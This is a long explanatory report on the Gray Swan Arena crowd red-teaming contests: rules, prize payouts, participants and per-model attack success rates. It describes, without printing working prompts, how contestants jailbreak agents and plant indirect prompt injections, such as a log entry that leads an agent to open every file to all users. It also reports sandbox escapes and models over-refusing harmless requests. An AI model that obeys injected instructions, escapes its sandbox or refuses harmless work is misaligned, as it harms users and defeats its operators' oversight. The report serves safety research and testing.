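# The Gray Swan Arena red-teamer community: leaderboards, prize payouts and participants

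## What is the Gray Swan Arena, and how does a contest work?

The Gray Swan Arena is a public website where people compete for cash prizes by getting AI models to break their own rules. The Pittsburgh AI security company Gray Swan runs it, and AI developers and government institutes sponsor the larger prize pools. By early December 2026, the company had tested 147 models in 19 contests, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results.

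Computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University founded Gray Swan, and its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, is an associate professor there. Gray Swan's *Latest News* page names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its security platform and reports a $40 million round of venture capital co-led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. Contestants in the Arena attack models from all three developers, so Gray Swan earns money from companies whose models it tests. Most of the published figures about the Arena also come from Gray Swan.

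The first contest began on September 7, 2024. Dziemian (2024) announced it in *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, telling entrants to break as many language models as they could, as quickly as possible. Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 participants and 25 models, and on October 28 it turned the event into a permanent site. It reasoned that professional testers are useful but cannot predict what will happen once a model is open to everyone. It expected a large, varied crowd competing for money to give developers an early look at this under controlled conditions.

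### What contestants try to do

Red-teamers test a system by attacking it, with permission, to find its faults. The simplest attack in the Arena is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a contestant might jailbreak a chatbot by getting it to write a fake news article that its rules forbid.

An agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes actions as well as answering in a chat. It might read a customer's email, look up the order and issue a refund. Agents read material written by strangers, which gives attackers a second way to manipulate them. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads during a task, such as a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. In an example from Gray Swan (2025), a user asks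 an agent to analyze some log files. An attacker has planted one of the entries, and the agent ends up giving every user access to every file on the system.

For each contest the organizers write a list of behaviors. A behavior is one specific forbidden outcome, with criteria for what counts as success. In the 2025 contest that the next part follows, the behaviors fell into four groups:

- **Confidentiality breaches.** A medical assistant shows one patient another patient's records.
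- **Conflicting objectives.** The agent takes up a goal that overrides its guidelines. A mild, invented case would be a travel assistant with orders to find the cheapest fare that starts pushing the dearest one.
- **Forbidden information.** A homework helper, whose job is to give hints, finishes the student's whole assignment.
- **Forbidden actions.** A shopping agent completes a purchase that its rules rule out for a 14-year-old customer.

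Gray Swan also paid for over-refusals, cases where a model refused a harmless request. Without a check like this, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

A break is a submission that the judges accept as showing the behavior. A unique break counts once for each combination of model and behavior, so a contestant who finds a second way to get the same behavior from the same model gains nothing on the main leaderboard.

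### One contest from start to finish

The UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed to the $171,800 prize pool. Gray Swan published the challenge's rules and results, which makes it a good example of how a contest works.

A newcomer registered one account and opened a browser chat with an agent that had simulated tools. The agent could appear to search a database or send a payment, but nothing it did reached a real bank or hospital. The contestant knew what the agent was supposed to do and which behavior to aim for, but not which model was behind it. Gray Swan hid all 22 models under code names, mostly those of stars, and under its *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* rules, anyone who tried to identify them risked disqualification.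 *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the research paper on the contest, explains that some of the models were not yet public. Gray Swan later disclosed that Polaris, for instance, was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, but it kept the identities of seven models secret at the developers' request.

New behaviors and models were released in four waves, one each Saturday at 1 p.m. Eastern time. The first three waves lasted a week each and the last about eight and a half days, and by the end there were 44 behaviors. Someone who joined in the third week therefore still had new targets to attack and new prizes to compete for.

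For a direct attack, the contestant wrote to the agent. For an indirect attack, the contestant posed as a third party and wrote text, such as a web page or log entry, that one of the agent's tools would return to it. Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts in the month. Gray Swan has used "attempt" in more than one sense. The chats in its 2025 results table add up to almost exactly 1.8 million, so an attempt in that contest was a whole chat, however many messages it contained. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an attempt is a single message from the user, so rates from the two cannot be compared.

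A contestant who thought an attack on the agent had worked submitted the chat. A panel of AI judges ruled on it immediately, so contestants could adjust an attack and try again within minutes. The model itself had to produce most of the harmful content, presumably so that nobody could paste in a forbidden text and have the model repeat it. Contestants who disagreed with the AI judges could appeal to a human reviewer. If the appeal succeeded, the original submission time counted, which mattered because speed broke ties and some bounties went only to whoever was first.

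The human reviewers came from government. Before and during the contest, Gray Swan said that staff of UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would calibrate the automated judges and hear appeals. In its May 2025 results, Gray Swan wrote that UK AISI had helped calibrate the automated judging and had handled all the manual appeals, and it credited the US institute as co-judge without naming a task. The US institute probably had the smaller role, as Gray Swan (2025) announced that it had officially joined only on April 2, when the last wave was already under way and four days remained. Under this arrangement, the developers whose models were under attack did not make the final decision on disputed breaks, though UK AISI, which decided the appeals, was also the contest's main sponsor.

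When the contest closed, the sponsoring developers received the full set of attacks to build their own tests and evaluate their next models. The researchers also made a benchmark, a fixed test that they can run on any new model. They filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and kept up to five for each pair of behavior and model, for a total of 4,700 attacks. They planned to keep the benchmark's leaderboard private so that developers could not tune their models to known attacks.

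### Who may enter, and with what tools

Gray Swan's general rules, as posted on its site in June 2025, set a minimum age of 18 and barred participation from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. Each person could hold only one account. Gray Swan's employees and current contractors could not win prizes, which matters because the company recruits from the community. Everyone who submitted an attack gave Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable, worldwide license to use and share it for any purpose.

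Contestants could not discuss or share jailbreaks until Gray Swan had awarded all the prizes for that challenge. In the spring 2025 contest, the ban lasted longer, until 30 days after the contest ended. The rule protects the competition, since other contestants could use a shared jailbreak to win prizes. It may also give developers some time before an attack becomes widely known, though Gray Swan did not give that as a reason.

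Gray Swan's 2025 rules required contestants to craft every entry by hand and banned scripts, bots and other automated tools for writing or submitting jailbreaks. Such a ban would have made little sense in the *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), which Gray Swan ran in November and December with the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box. Contestants broke into practice computer networks, either alone with their usual hacking tools or by guiding an AI coding agent. The aim was to measure how much the agents helped. The published rules limited which systems people could attack and forbade interference with other contestants, but did not ban automation.

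It is less clear whether Gray Swan still requires handwritten attacks in 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that a human participant must drive each agent under test, and that anyone caught ignoring an agent that does things it shouldn't is barred from that competition and future ones. This rule addresses the risk that an agent does harm while nobody is watching, whereas the 2025 ban on scripts kept the contest fair between people. Kahn describes the new rule in one sentence, without quoting it, and does not say whether contestants may now have an AI write their attacks.

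### From chatbots to agents

Most of the early contests tested what a model would write. Gray Swan's online list of challenges from June 2025 includes contests on harmful answers over several messages, jailbreaks that combined pictures with text, and harmful computer code. In the spring 2025 challenge, participants attacked agents, and later contests focused on indirect prompt injection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the AI developer Reflection AI with its model Beam, lists rounds of one such contest in late 2025 and at least five more between January and August 2026. The scenarios covered coding, computer use and other tool use, and contestants tried to make agents leak private data, destroy files or send money. Developers also took part in the analysis, and the paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) on a public contest of this kind has co-authors from OpenAI,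 Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI and CAISI.

Fredrikson told Kahn that the shift happened because the products changed. In 2024 most AI applications were chatbots, and the models were bad at following their own policies. By 2026 companies were deploying agents, and their models had become much harder to break. Attacking an agent also takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, because the contestant has to set up the environment where the agent will find the hidden text, and fewer people can or want to do this.

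Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026, as what Fredrikson calls Arena 2.0. The redesigned site gives newcomers an easier start, with beginner challenges that stay open when no major contest is running. It also offers training certificates that participants can show to employers, and top performers can be invited to do paid testing work. Gray Swan had already started weekly practice challenges, called Proving Ground, in June 2025, with new tasks every Wednesday (Gray Swan, 2025). *Gray Swan relaunches Arena with USD $300,000 challenge* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the new design as more game-like.

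The new site launched with the company's largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which ran for three weeks and offered $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Its targets were what Reflection AI calls production agent harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and passes it information, and a production harness is the kind customers use. These targets are closer to real conditions than the simulated agents of 2025.

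It also makes the consequences more serious if something goes wrong. The Arena's agents work in sandboxes, closed environments designed to keep their actions from affecting anything outside. Gray Swan attacks these sandboxes, and has third parties do the same, to see whether an agent could escape. It also monitors the agents for signs that one has. Fredrikson told Kahn that every model on the public Arena has its guardrails on. (Some of the private contests that Gray Swan runs for developers use models without them.) In September 2026, he said on the CyberScoop podcast, in *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, that the recent sandbox escapes had happened in tests of hacking ability with the guardrails off, not in safety testing. He has an interest in that distinction because he runs a safety-testing company. Arena contestants are also paid to get past the guardrails, so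 containing an agent depends mostly on the sandbox and the monitoring.

### Where the attacks go

Gray Swan sells two products alongside the Arena. Shade automatically attacks a customer's AI system to find its weaknesses, and Cygnal sits in front of a running system and blocks attacks. Lagonsin reports that techniques discovered by contestants feed into both products, and the company presents the three as a continuous loop of discovery, testing and protection. The tests behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also come from Arena attacks. Gray Swan sells the contests themselves to model developers as well. Its web page *Test Safety at Scale* offers them challenges against a specific model or type of risk, with findings they can cite in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model.

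In March 2025, however, Gray Swan told contestants on the page for that spring's challenge that it did not train its defenses on their attacks, and that their work went to help the developers and UK AISI. Both statements could be true if the company studies the techniques but keeps the attack texts out of Cygnal's training data, or if it changed its policy during the following year and a half. The license in Gray Swan's general rules allows either, since it covers any purpose.

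## How are participants ranked and paid?

Gray Swan ranks contestants mainly by how many unique breaks they find, and each contest has its own prize pool. The pools have ranged from $1,000, for a contest to get OpenAI's o1 model to reveal its hidden reasoning, to $300,000, for Indirect Prompt Injection Black (IPI Black). The table lists the prizes offered in the main contests, and a blank cell means the figure is unknown.

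| Contest | Dates | Prizes offered | Sponsors | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking Championship | September–October 2024 | $40,000 | | 631 |
| Agent Red-Teaming | March 8–April 6, 2025 | $171,800 | UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Almost 2,000 (161 winners) |
| Visual Vulnerabilities | Spring 2025 | $60,000 | | |
| Dangerous Reasoning | From May 10, 2025 | $20,000 | | |
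| First IPI contest | Three weeks in late 2025 | $40,000 | UK AISI and AI developers | 464 |
| Machine-in-the-Middle | November 1–December 14, 2025 | $100,000 in cash and other prizes | Hack The Box, UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon | |
| Later IPI rounds | January–August 2026 | | | |
| IPI Black | Three weeks from October 20, 2026 | $300,000 | Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI | |
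| Hazard Hunt | November 16–27, 2026 | | | 4,508 (1,179 with a break) |

The figures for the first IPI contest come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), and the participant count for Agent Red-Teaming comes from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. The other figures come from Gray Swan or its sponsors. The table leaves out several early contests. The largest of these, Harmful AI Assistant, paid $40,000, according to Gray Swan.

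### What each prize rewards

Agent Red-Teaming, the spring 2025 contest described above, has the most detailed published rules. Gray Swan divided the $171,800 into five kinds of prize.

Half the prize money, $86,000, went to leaderboards that ranked contestants by total breaks. Only unique breaks counted, so contestants gained by moving on to targets they had not yet broken. Speed decided ties. Each of the first three weeks had its own leaderboard, which started from zero and paid the top 40 or 60 people. A fourth covered the whole month and paid the top 100.

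Gray Swan shared out another $45,000 by number of breaks. It split the money into three pools of $15,000, one for each part of the contest, and divided each pool equally among the breaks from that part, counting only the first 15,000. If contestants made 3,000 breaks in one part, each break earned $5. People with no hope of a high rank therefore still had a reason to keep going, and Gray Swan knew in advance how much it would pay.

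Gray Swan also offered 86 first-break bounties of $300 each, or $25,800 in all. Each went to the first contestant to break a given model on every behavior in that week's release. This rewarded people who chose one model and worked on it immediately. In the second week, the contestant P1njec70r claimed the first bounty 58 minutes after the new behaviors came out, according to Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*. The bounties also suited specialists. Smk earned $250 for finishing 90th overall and $1,800 for winning six bounties.

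The fourth prize paid $500 to each of the 20 people who reported the most distinct over-refusals, which are harmless requests that a model refuses. These reports did not add to a contestant's total of breaks, so few people would probably have looked for over-refusals without a separate reward. Ten of the 20 winners were not in the top 100 for breaks, which suggests that this prize brought in people who were not winning much elsewhere.

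The last $5,000 went to newcomers, with $100 each for the first 50 people to score their first break in the Arena. Gray Swan's minimum payout was also $100, and smaller winnings carried over to future contests.

Gray Swan sometimes rewards the quality of an attack rather than speed. In August 2025 it held a small contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, which people could enter only through an unlisted link on a sticker. A race would have been unfair because some attendees would get a sticker earlier than others. The rules on Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* page instead offered four $250 prizes for quality, with proposed categories that included the most elegant exploit and the successful attack that used the least text.

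### Why fourth place earned more than first

Gray Swan published the total winnings of the Agent Red-Teaming top ten in May 2025. Its leaderboard lists most of the individual prizes, and the volume column below shows what remains of each total after subtracting them. The remainder is about a dollar per break for all ten people, which is what the rules imply for a pool that reached its limit of 15,000 breaks.

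| Rank | Username | Breaks | Overall board | Weekly boards | First-break bounties | Over-refusals | Volume | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zardav | 924 | $2,000 | $1,750 | $2,700 | | $882 | $7,332 |
| 2 | Wyatt Walls | 924 | $1,750 | $1,750 | $1,500 | | $914 | $5,914 |
| 3 | Bob1 | 924 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $2,400 | $500 | $840 | $6,740 |
| 4 | Clovis Mint | 924 | $1,250 | $3,250 | $3,300 | $500 | $962 | $9,262 |
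| 5 | Strigiformes | 924 | $1,000 | $1,200 | $600 | | $859 | $3,659 |
| 6 | P1njec70r | 910 | $500 | $1,500 | $3,600 | | $836 | $6,436 |
| 7 | diogenesofsinope | 899 | $500 | $1,500 | | | $932 | $2,932 |
| 8 | _Stellaris | 848 | $500 | $1,200 | $1,200 | | $775 | $3,675 |
| 9 | Philip | 843 | $500 | $1,200 | | | $855 | $2,555 |
| 10 | Scrattlebeard | 835 | $500 | $1,500 | $2,400 | | $805 | $5,205 |

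Clovis Mint came fourth overall but earned $9,262.44, while zardav, in first place, earned $7,331.59. Although zardav earned $750 more from the overall leaderboard, Clovis Mint made up for that by winning all three weekly leaderboards, two more first-break bounties and an over-refusal prize.

Five people tied at 924 breaks, which was almost certainly the highest possible score, although Gray Swan does not say so. The contest had 44 behaviors, and 924 is 21 times 44. There were 22 models, so one of them cannot have counted toward the ranking. The third week's results suggest that it was the model code-named Orion. P1njec70r had broken Orion on all of that week's behaviors by March 26, three days before the week ended, yet finished with 220 breaks, tied with four others. That is the maximum for 11 behaviors and the 20 models available from the start. The overall board stayed open for practice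 after the contest, and nobody had passed 924 by October 2025.

If 924 was the limit, the top five had broken everything that counted and were ranked only by speed. OpenAI's o3 joined the contest late, and the first person to break it on all the final week's behaviors did so at 5:42 a.m. Pacific time on April 6, about 15 hours before the contest closed. Nobody could have reached 924 before then, so the top five must all have finished in those last hours. The $1,000 difference between the first and fifth prizes on the overall board depended on the order in which they finished. Further down, the ranking reflected how many breaks people had found, with 835 for tenth place and 163 for hundredth.

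More than nine in ten participants won nothing. The top ten won about $53,700 between them, 31% of the pool, and the other 151 winners averaged about $780. The first-break bounties concentrated the money most. The top ten won 59 of those 86 bounties, but only about 19% of the money awarded for volume.

The prize money cost the sponsors about $2.77 per break, or a little under 10 cents per attempt, excluding the cost of the models, the platform and the staff. The first IPI contest paid about $4.60 per successful attack, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates and left out a warm-up round. Most attacks in that contest also had to leave no sign of the manipulation in the agent's final answer, which made success harder. Both contests offered about $86 per participant.

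### The standing leaderboard

Gray Swan also ranks people across contests. In 2025 its home page listed the top 15 by total winnings, led by Wyatt Walls with $10,870, Solomon Zoe with $10,665 and Bob1 with $9,516. Together, the 15 had won about $108,700, or 31% of the prize money recorded on the page. One large contest could decide a person's position. Clovis Mint was fourth with $9,483, and all but about $220 of that came from the Agent Red-Teaming contest. Solomon Zoe finished 36th in that contest and earned most of their winnings in others.

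A ranking by winnings changes only when there is money to win, and the top 15 had the same totals in October 2025 as in June, when Gray Swan posted an earlier version of the list. Proving Ground, a weekly practice series, lets people keep competing between the big contests. It has no prize money, but Gray Swan awards 10 points for each break and recognizes people who are first to break a model or who take part several weeks in a row. Each week has four new behaviors, and the rules mention 24 models, so a contestant who broke every model on every behavior would earn 960 points. When the series began, McDermott wrote in *OwlSec x Gray Swan AI* that its results feed directly into a redesigned leaderboard.

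A high position on the points leaderboard can therefore reflect regular practice as much as success in the paid contests. It may also reflect skill with AI tools, because Proving Ground's rules let people use AI to help write their jailbreaks as long as they send every message themselves. The Agent Red-Teaming rules did not allow people to use AI this way.

### Prizes offered and prizes paid

The amount paid to contestants can be lower than the advertised prize pool. In October 2025, the Arena's home page listed the prizes for Agent Red-Teaming, Visual Vulnerabilities and Dangerous Reasoning as fully awarded. For Single Turn Harmful Outputs, which continues the format of the 2024 championship, it showed $38,000 of $42,000 awarded. The championship has no separate entry, so the $38,000 probably includes its prizes. In Agent Red-Teaming, the top 100 on the overall board were due $45,000 under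 the rules, but the prizes on the final board add up to $42,500.

The payouts from the later contests are less clear. Before Machine-in-the-Middle began, Gray Swan advertised $100,000 in "cash & prizes" from Hack The Box, some of which may not have been money. Kahn reported IPI Black's $300,000 pool on the day the contest opened, with new attack scenarios to follow each week until November 2. Gray Swan does not appear to have published the winners or individual payouts by early December 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the contest as a bug bounty (a payment for reporting a security flaw) and lists it among the outside evaluations of Beam before release.

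Gray Swan's published totals for payments to red-teamers do not quite agree. On June 24, 2025, it said it had paid them more than $370,000. Its home page still gave the total as "$350K+" in October, and the awards listed there add up to $349,800. The page had listed the same awards in June, so the dates do not explain the difference of at least $20,000. The June announcement may have included payments that the home page left out.

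By December 2026, Gray Swan put its total payouts at more than $1 million across 19 contests, so it had paid roughly $630,000 of that in about the previous year and a half. The first IPI contest, Machine-in-the-Middle and IPI Black together offered $440,000. Even if Gray Swan counts all of that as paid, about $190,000 must have come from other contests, such as the IPI rounds earlier in 2026 and Hazard Hunt.

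## Who takes part, and what do they gain besides prize money?

Most members of the Arena community don't enter any given contest. Gray Swan advertises a network of more than 23,000 red-teamers, but just under 2,000 people entered its big contest in spring 2025, and only 464 entered the first indirect prompt injection contest later that year. Competitors include security engineers, a lawyer and complete beginners, and a few have used their results to get paid work.

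### How large is the community?

Published figures for the community's size differ mainly because they cover different groups. In 2025, Gray Swan listed "6.6K+ Community Members" on the Arena's home page without explaining who qualified. It was probably counting people on its Discord server, where contestants chat. In *Agent Red-Teaming*, an article on Gray Swan's site, former contestant Ayla Croft put the server's membership at nearly 7,000 after the spring 2025 contest.

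The figure of 15,000 also comes from Discord. Fredrikson, the chief executive, told Kahn in October 2026 that the community had reached that size on the original Arena and had not shrunk since. The server had fewer than half that many members when Croft was writing, so most of the growth must have come after the spring 2025 contest. Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* (2026) describes the 15,000 as security professionals, but joining a Discord server does not require a job in security.

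It is unclear who is included in the largest figure. Gray Swan's web page selling contests to developers refers to both "23,000+ people" and "23,000+ adversarial researchers." Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* describes over 23,000 red-teamers discovering new vulnerabilities daily, which can only be true of the group as a whole. Since the number is so much larger than the Discord membership, it may include everyone who has ever opened an Arena account.

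Some of these members may have joined without much intention of competing. In 2025, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!* advertised a draw for five Apple laptops alongside the spring contest, and people could improve their chances by inviting friends.

Contest attendance is a better guide than Discord membership to how many people do the work. The late 2025 contest had 464 participants, equivalent to between 3% and 7% of the Discord membership, depending on how large the server was by then. (CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives the number as over 400.) In the spring 2025 contest, the average participant opened more than 900 chats in a month.

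The most recent count is the hardest to interpret because it may cover more than one contest. Gray Swan lists 4,508 red-teamers, 1,179 of whom had at least one break, directly below the entry for Hazard Hunt, its November 2026 contest. But the same block of figures lists 26 tested models, while the Hazard Hunt entry lists 24. If the count is for Hazard Hunt alone, that contest drew more than twice as many people as the spring 2025 contest, and about three in four of them never broke a model.

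### The people behind the usernames

Gray Swan does not appear to have published a breakdown of its contestants by occupation, age or country. After the first contest, it called them "hackers and bug bounty hunters." By the following summer it was trying to attract newcomers, and told them that some of its best red-teamers had started with no formal background and that writers, lawyers and students could find a place. The individual accounts come mostly from people who did well, at least two of whom went on to work with the company.

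Fredrikson told Kahn that the best red-teamer of the Arena's early days was a Melbourne lawyer with a knack for fooling models. The early contests mostly involved getting a chatbot to write something, which takes more skill with language than with computers, so a lawyer's success is perhaps unsurprising.

Kameron Bettridge had a more conventional background. Forbes describes him as a 23-year-old security engineer at the game company Blizzard Entertainment. He had earned $10,000 from the Arena in almost a year, which Forbes notes is not a lot for a highly paid software engineer. He started for fun, and told Forbes that he had never fully supported AI and sometimes found it funny to watch a model fail. He later decided the testing mattered because anyone in the world can now use very strong models. Forbes also credits him with more than 1,000 challenges, which must mean individual targets,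 as the Arena has held only 19 contests.

Bettridge competes as Clovis Mint, who finished fourth in spring 2025 and won more money than anyone else in the top ten. He made that connection public himself in an interview with Croft, which gives his first name, username and job at Blizzard. His favorite task was to get a finance agent to explain why cereal is a soup. He found indirect attacks much harder than direct ones, and he had the most trouble getting an agent to adopt a goal that conflicted with its guidelines. On one indirect task, he spent several hours making small changes to an approach that had worked on most of the other models, then started from scratch and succeeded in ten minutes.

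He also told Croft that he had asked Claude to write material for one very long prompt. The contest's published rules required participants to craft their entries by hand, but Gray Swan printed the remark without comment. The company may have cared mainly about scripts and bots, or it may not have enforced the rule strictly.

Croft had also competed, and in *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits* describes finishing 31st in the 2024 championship with 1,900 points, when the leaders had about 2,300. Croft was competing from Puerto Rico, which was recovering from a storm, and the internet connection kept failing. Each attack had to work in a single message, but Croft had learned at DEF CON to persuade a model gradually over a long conversation. Because the first person to break each model won a prize, everyone was also working quickly on subjects they might never have dealt with before.

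*Gray Swan Ultimate Jailbreaking Competition finished* (syvb, 2024), a post by another prizewinner from that championship, includes the email announcing a $2,000 award and links to an explanation of how syvb beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The award was 5% of the prize pool.

Beginners have written fewer accounts. One of them wrote *My First AI Red Team* (2026) after a weekend at a Gray Swan event. The writer had no experience of red-teaming but read about it beforehand and broke several models. The writer gained an introduction to the field, and the post ends by inviting people who work in AI safety to get in touch. An AI helped to write the post, and the post's theory of how models evaluate requests is guesswork, but the account suggests that newcomers could still get results in 2026.

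### What happens on Discord and X

Croft's 2024 account describes the Discord server in the most detail. Contestants gathered there to troubleshoot and plan, and when someone ran into a glitch, others quickly offered advice. Croft was surprised by so much goodwill among people competing for the same money, and enjoyed the company more than the points.

It is hard to tell how much of this help concerned the attacks themselves. The rules forbid contestants from sharing jailbreaks while prizes are open, but Croft remembers people swapping tips, and later wrote that members of the server were "sharing tactics, teaming up, and trading memes." Presumably contestants can discuss a general approach but can't share the text of a working jailbreak. Croft doesn't say in either article exactly what moderators allow.

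Some contestants publish their methods once a contest's ban on doing so ends. Wyatt Walls, who came second in the spring 2025 contest, posts on X as LeftHandDraft. On May 8, two days after the contest's 30-day ban ended, he posted a thread on how he had attacked the agents. He was surprised by how gullible they were, and he warned readers that his prompts were not best practice because the competition had been a race. A thread like that may help someone build a reputation in this field as much as a place on the leaderboard. Later contestants can also learn from it.

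Gray Swan has arranged some of the teaching itself. It built the first Proving Ground tasks with Kevin Roberts and his cybersecurity community, OwlSec. During launch week, Roberts gave a live walkthrough on OwlSec's Discord server, which McDermott recommended to anyone who felt stuck. Gray Swan's rules keep Proving Ground submissions private until 30 days after an event ends, so either Roberts kept to general strategy or the company made an exception for him.

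There is less evidence connecting the Gray Swan Arena to the older jailbreaking scene, where people break models as a hobby and often publish the results. One of that scene's best-known figures is Pliny, a pseudonymous poster on X associated with a community called BASI. In September 2024, the month the Gray Swan Arena opened, Pliny and BASI helped launch a different site, *RedTeam Arena*. LMSYS, a research group known for ranking chatbots, announced it as a place to play jailbreaking games, starting with one about getting a model to say a particular bad word. LMSYS reported thousands of players. The announcement does not mention Gray Swan. Some people probably use both sites, but they would be doing so as individuals.

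The two projects also viewed jailbreaks differently. LMSYS wrote that its game was not a bug bounty program, and that an easily persuaded model is no worse than others, only more controllable. It planned to release its data publicly after a short delay. Gray Swan treats each break as a safety failure, pays for it, and passes the attacks to the developers who sponsor the contest.

Croft mentions glitches in the new platform and an automatic filter that blacked out some models' answers before they could count as breaks, but praises the staff for keeping the site running and does not mention any quarrel over judging. Gray Swan did expect disagreements, and at its small DEF CON contest in 2025 it invited appeals from anyone who thought the automatic grader had been too harsh. Its own staff and outside security experts decided the appeals. A few friendly accounts are not enough to establish what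 the community thinks of the judging, because people who lost an appeal and gave up had less reason to write about it, and conversations on Discord are mostly not shared elsewhere.

### From contestant to colleague

Winners were offered career benefits from the start. When Dziemian announced the 2024 championship, he promised winners priority consideration for jobs and internships at Gray Swan. In spring 2025, the top ten won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI.

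All the hiring figures come from Gray Swan. In June 2025, the company reported that it had taken on more than ten contractors directly from the Arena, along with "multiple full-time hires" and some interns. Croft wrote that more than fourteen Arena winners had been hired or contracted, and that some of them now write the behaviors that other contestants try to produce. In a summer 2025 announcement, Gray Swan claimed to have connected "dozens" of participants to contracts and jobs. The last figure may be larger because it includes work for other employers, but the company did not name any.

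There is some evidence beyond these totals for at least two people. Croft's article describes Bettridge as a red-team engineer at Gray Swan who kept his job at Blizzard, and Bettridge says in the interview that he now thinks about how to make breaks "better, deeper, harder to game." Croft went from 31st place to writing for Gray Swan's website, and co-authored *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the research paper on the spring 2025 contest. UK AISI does not appear to have announced whether any of the ten interviews led to a job.

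People who accept such work cannot win Arena prizes while they are Gray Swan employees or contractors. For most, that would be a good trade, because steady contract work could soon pay more than the $10,000 that Bettridge had earned, and only a handful of contestants have won even that much. But the Arena loses some of its best attackers this way.

Gray Swan presents Proving Ground as the starting point for people who are not yet winning. It is free, and old tasks stay open in a library. Each participant gets a public profile to show employers, but the profile can be misleading because Gray Swan awards a skill label for every behavior someone attempts and recognizes people for taking part week after week, whether or not they succeed. An employer would learn more from the number of breaks and how difficult the models were to break.

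Gray Swan stressed when it launched the Proving Ground series that it was neither a course nor a certification, but the Arena relaunched in October 2026 does offer training certificates. The best evidence that employers value Gray Swan's credentials is a comment from an unnamed Discord member, quoted in the company's announcement. Until outside employers say they have hired someone because of a certificate, it is safer to treat one as proof of practice.

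The most selective work is in the closed arenas that Gray Swan runs for AI developers, where it vets participants and has them sign nondisclosure agreements. This is probably the most valuable experience the Arena can lead to, but the agreements may prevent red-teamers from showing it to their next employer. The agreements also make it hard for outsiders to check how many people do this work or what they earn.

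### Fewer people can do the work

In October 2026, Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people were able and willing to red-team the leading models as the attacks required more technical skill. He said the Discord community had not shrunk, but that Gray Swan had needed to work hard to keep its members engaged, and without that effort "it definitely would be shrinking."

The contest figures fit his account but do not prove it. The number of participants fell by about three quarters between the spring 2025 contest and the indirect prompt injection contest late that year, as you would expect if fewer people could do the work. But the prize pool also fell by about three quarters, so people may have had less reason to enter. If all 4,508 red-teamers in the November 2026 count took part in Hazard Hunt, that would be evidence against his account, though most of them would then have failed to break anything.

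Fredrikson thinks beginners can still enter the field. In his view, an undergraduate, even one from a nontechnical subject, could go from no experience to "pretty competent" without years of practice. The relaunch, which Gray Swan announced as a search for "the next generation of AI red teamers," depends on this being true. He also has a commercial reason to believe it, since a company that sells access to a large crowd needs new people to replace those who lose interest or take jobs. Gray Swan could test the claim by publishing how many people who start on the beginner challenges go on to break a model in a prize contest.

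## What has the crowd found, and how far can its results be trusted?

Contestants broke every model in the Arena's two best-documented contests, including models that resisted more than 98% of attempts. The results are most useful for comparing models within one contest. They are less reliable for estimating how often an attack would succeed against a real product, and rates from different contests can't show whether AI is getting safer.

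### Two contests in numbers

The attack success rate is the number of breaks divided by the number of attempts. In the spring 2025 agent contest, participants made about 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million chats, or about 3.5%. Gray Swan published rates for all 22 models, from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Even so, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that participants got every model to produce all 44 behaviors.

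That paper also gives an overall rate of 12.7%, with 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. These can't be shares of all chats, since no model's rate was above 6.49%. They may be shares of the attacks that contestants submitted for judging. The gap between the two is large enough that it is probably real.

In the first IPI contest, in late 2025, most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 chats with 13 models, or 3.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. This time, contestants did not get every model to produce every behavior. Of the 37 behaviors in the final count, they got all 37 from Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 13 from Opus 4.5.

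Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools such as shopping or email software (4.8%) and least often against coding agents (2.5%). The researchers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, and they suspect that these looked more like the models' safety training data. If so, results from the less realistic scenarios may overstate how vulnerable the models are.

Neither contest produced much evidence that more capable models are safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a hard science test, but the attack success rate was 8.5% for Gemini and 4.8% for Kimi. The IPI contest included only 13 models, too few to detect anything but a fairly strong relationship, so a modest one is still possible.

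CAISI, which helped with the analysis, stressed that the models differed sharply and suggested that such comparisons could help people choose a model for an agent. It also thinks contests are valuable because models increasingly resist known attacks, while a determined attacker will keep looking for new ones.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

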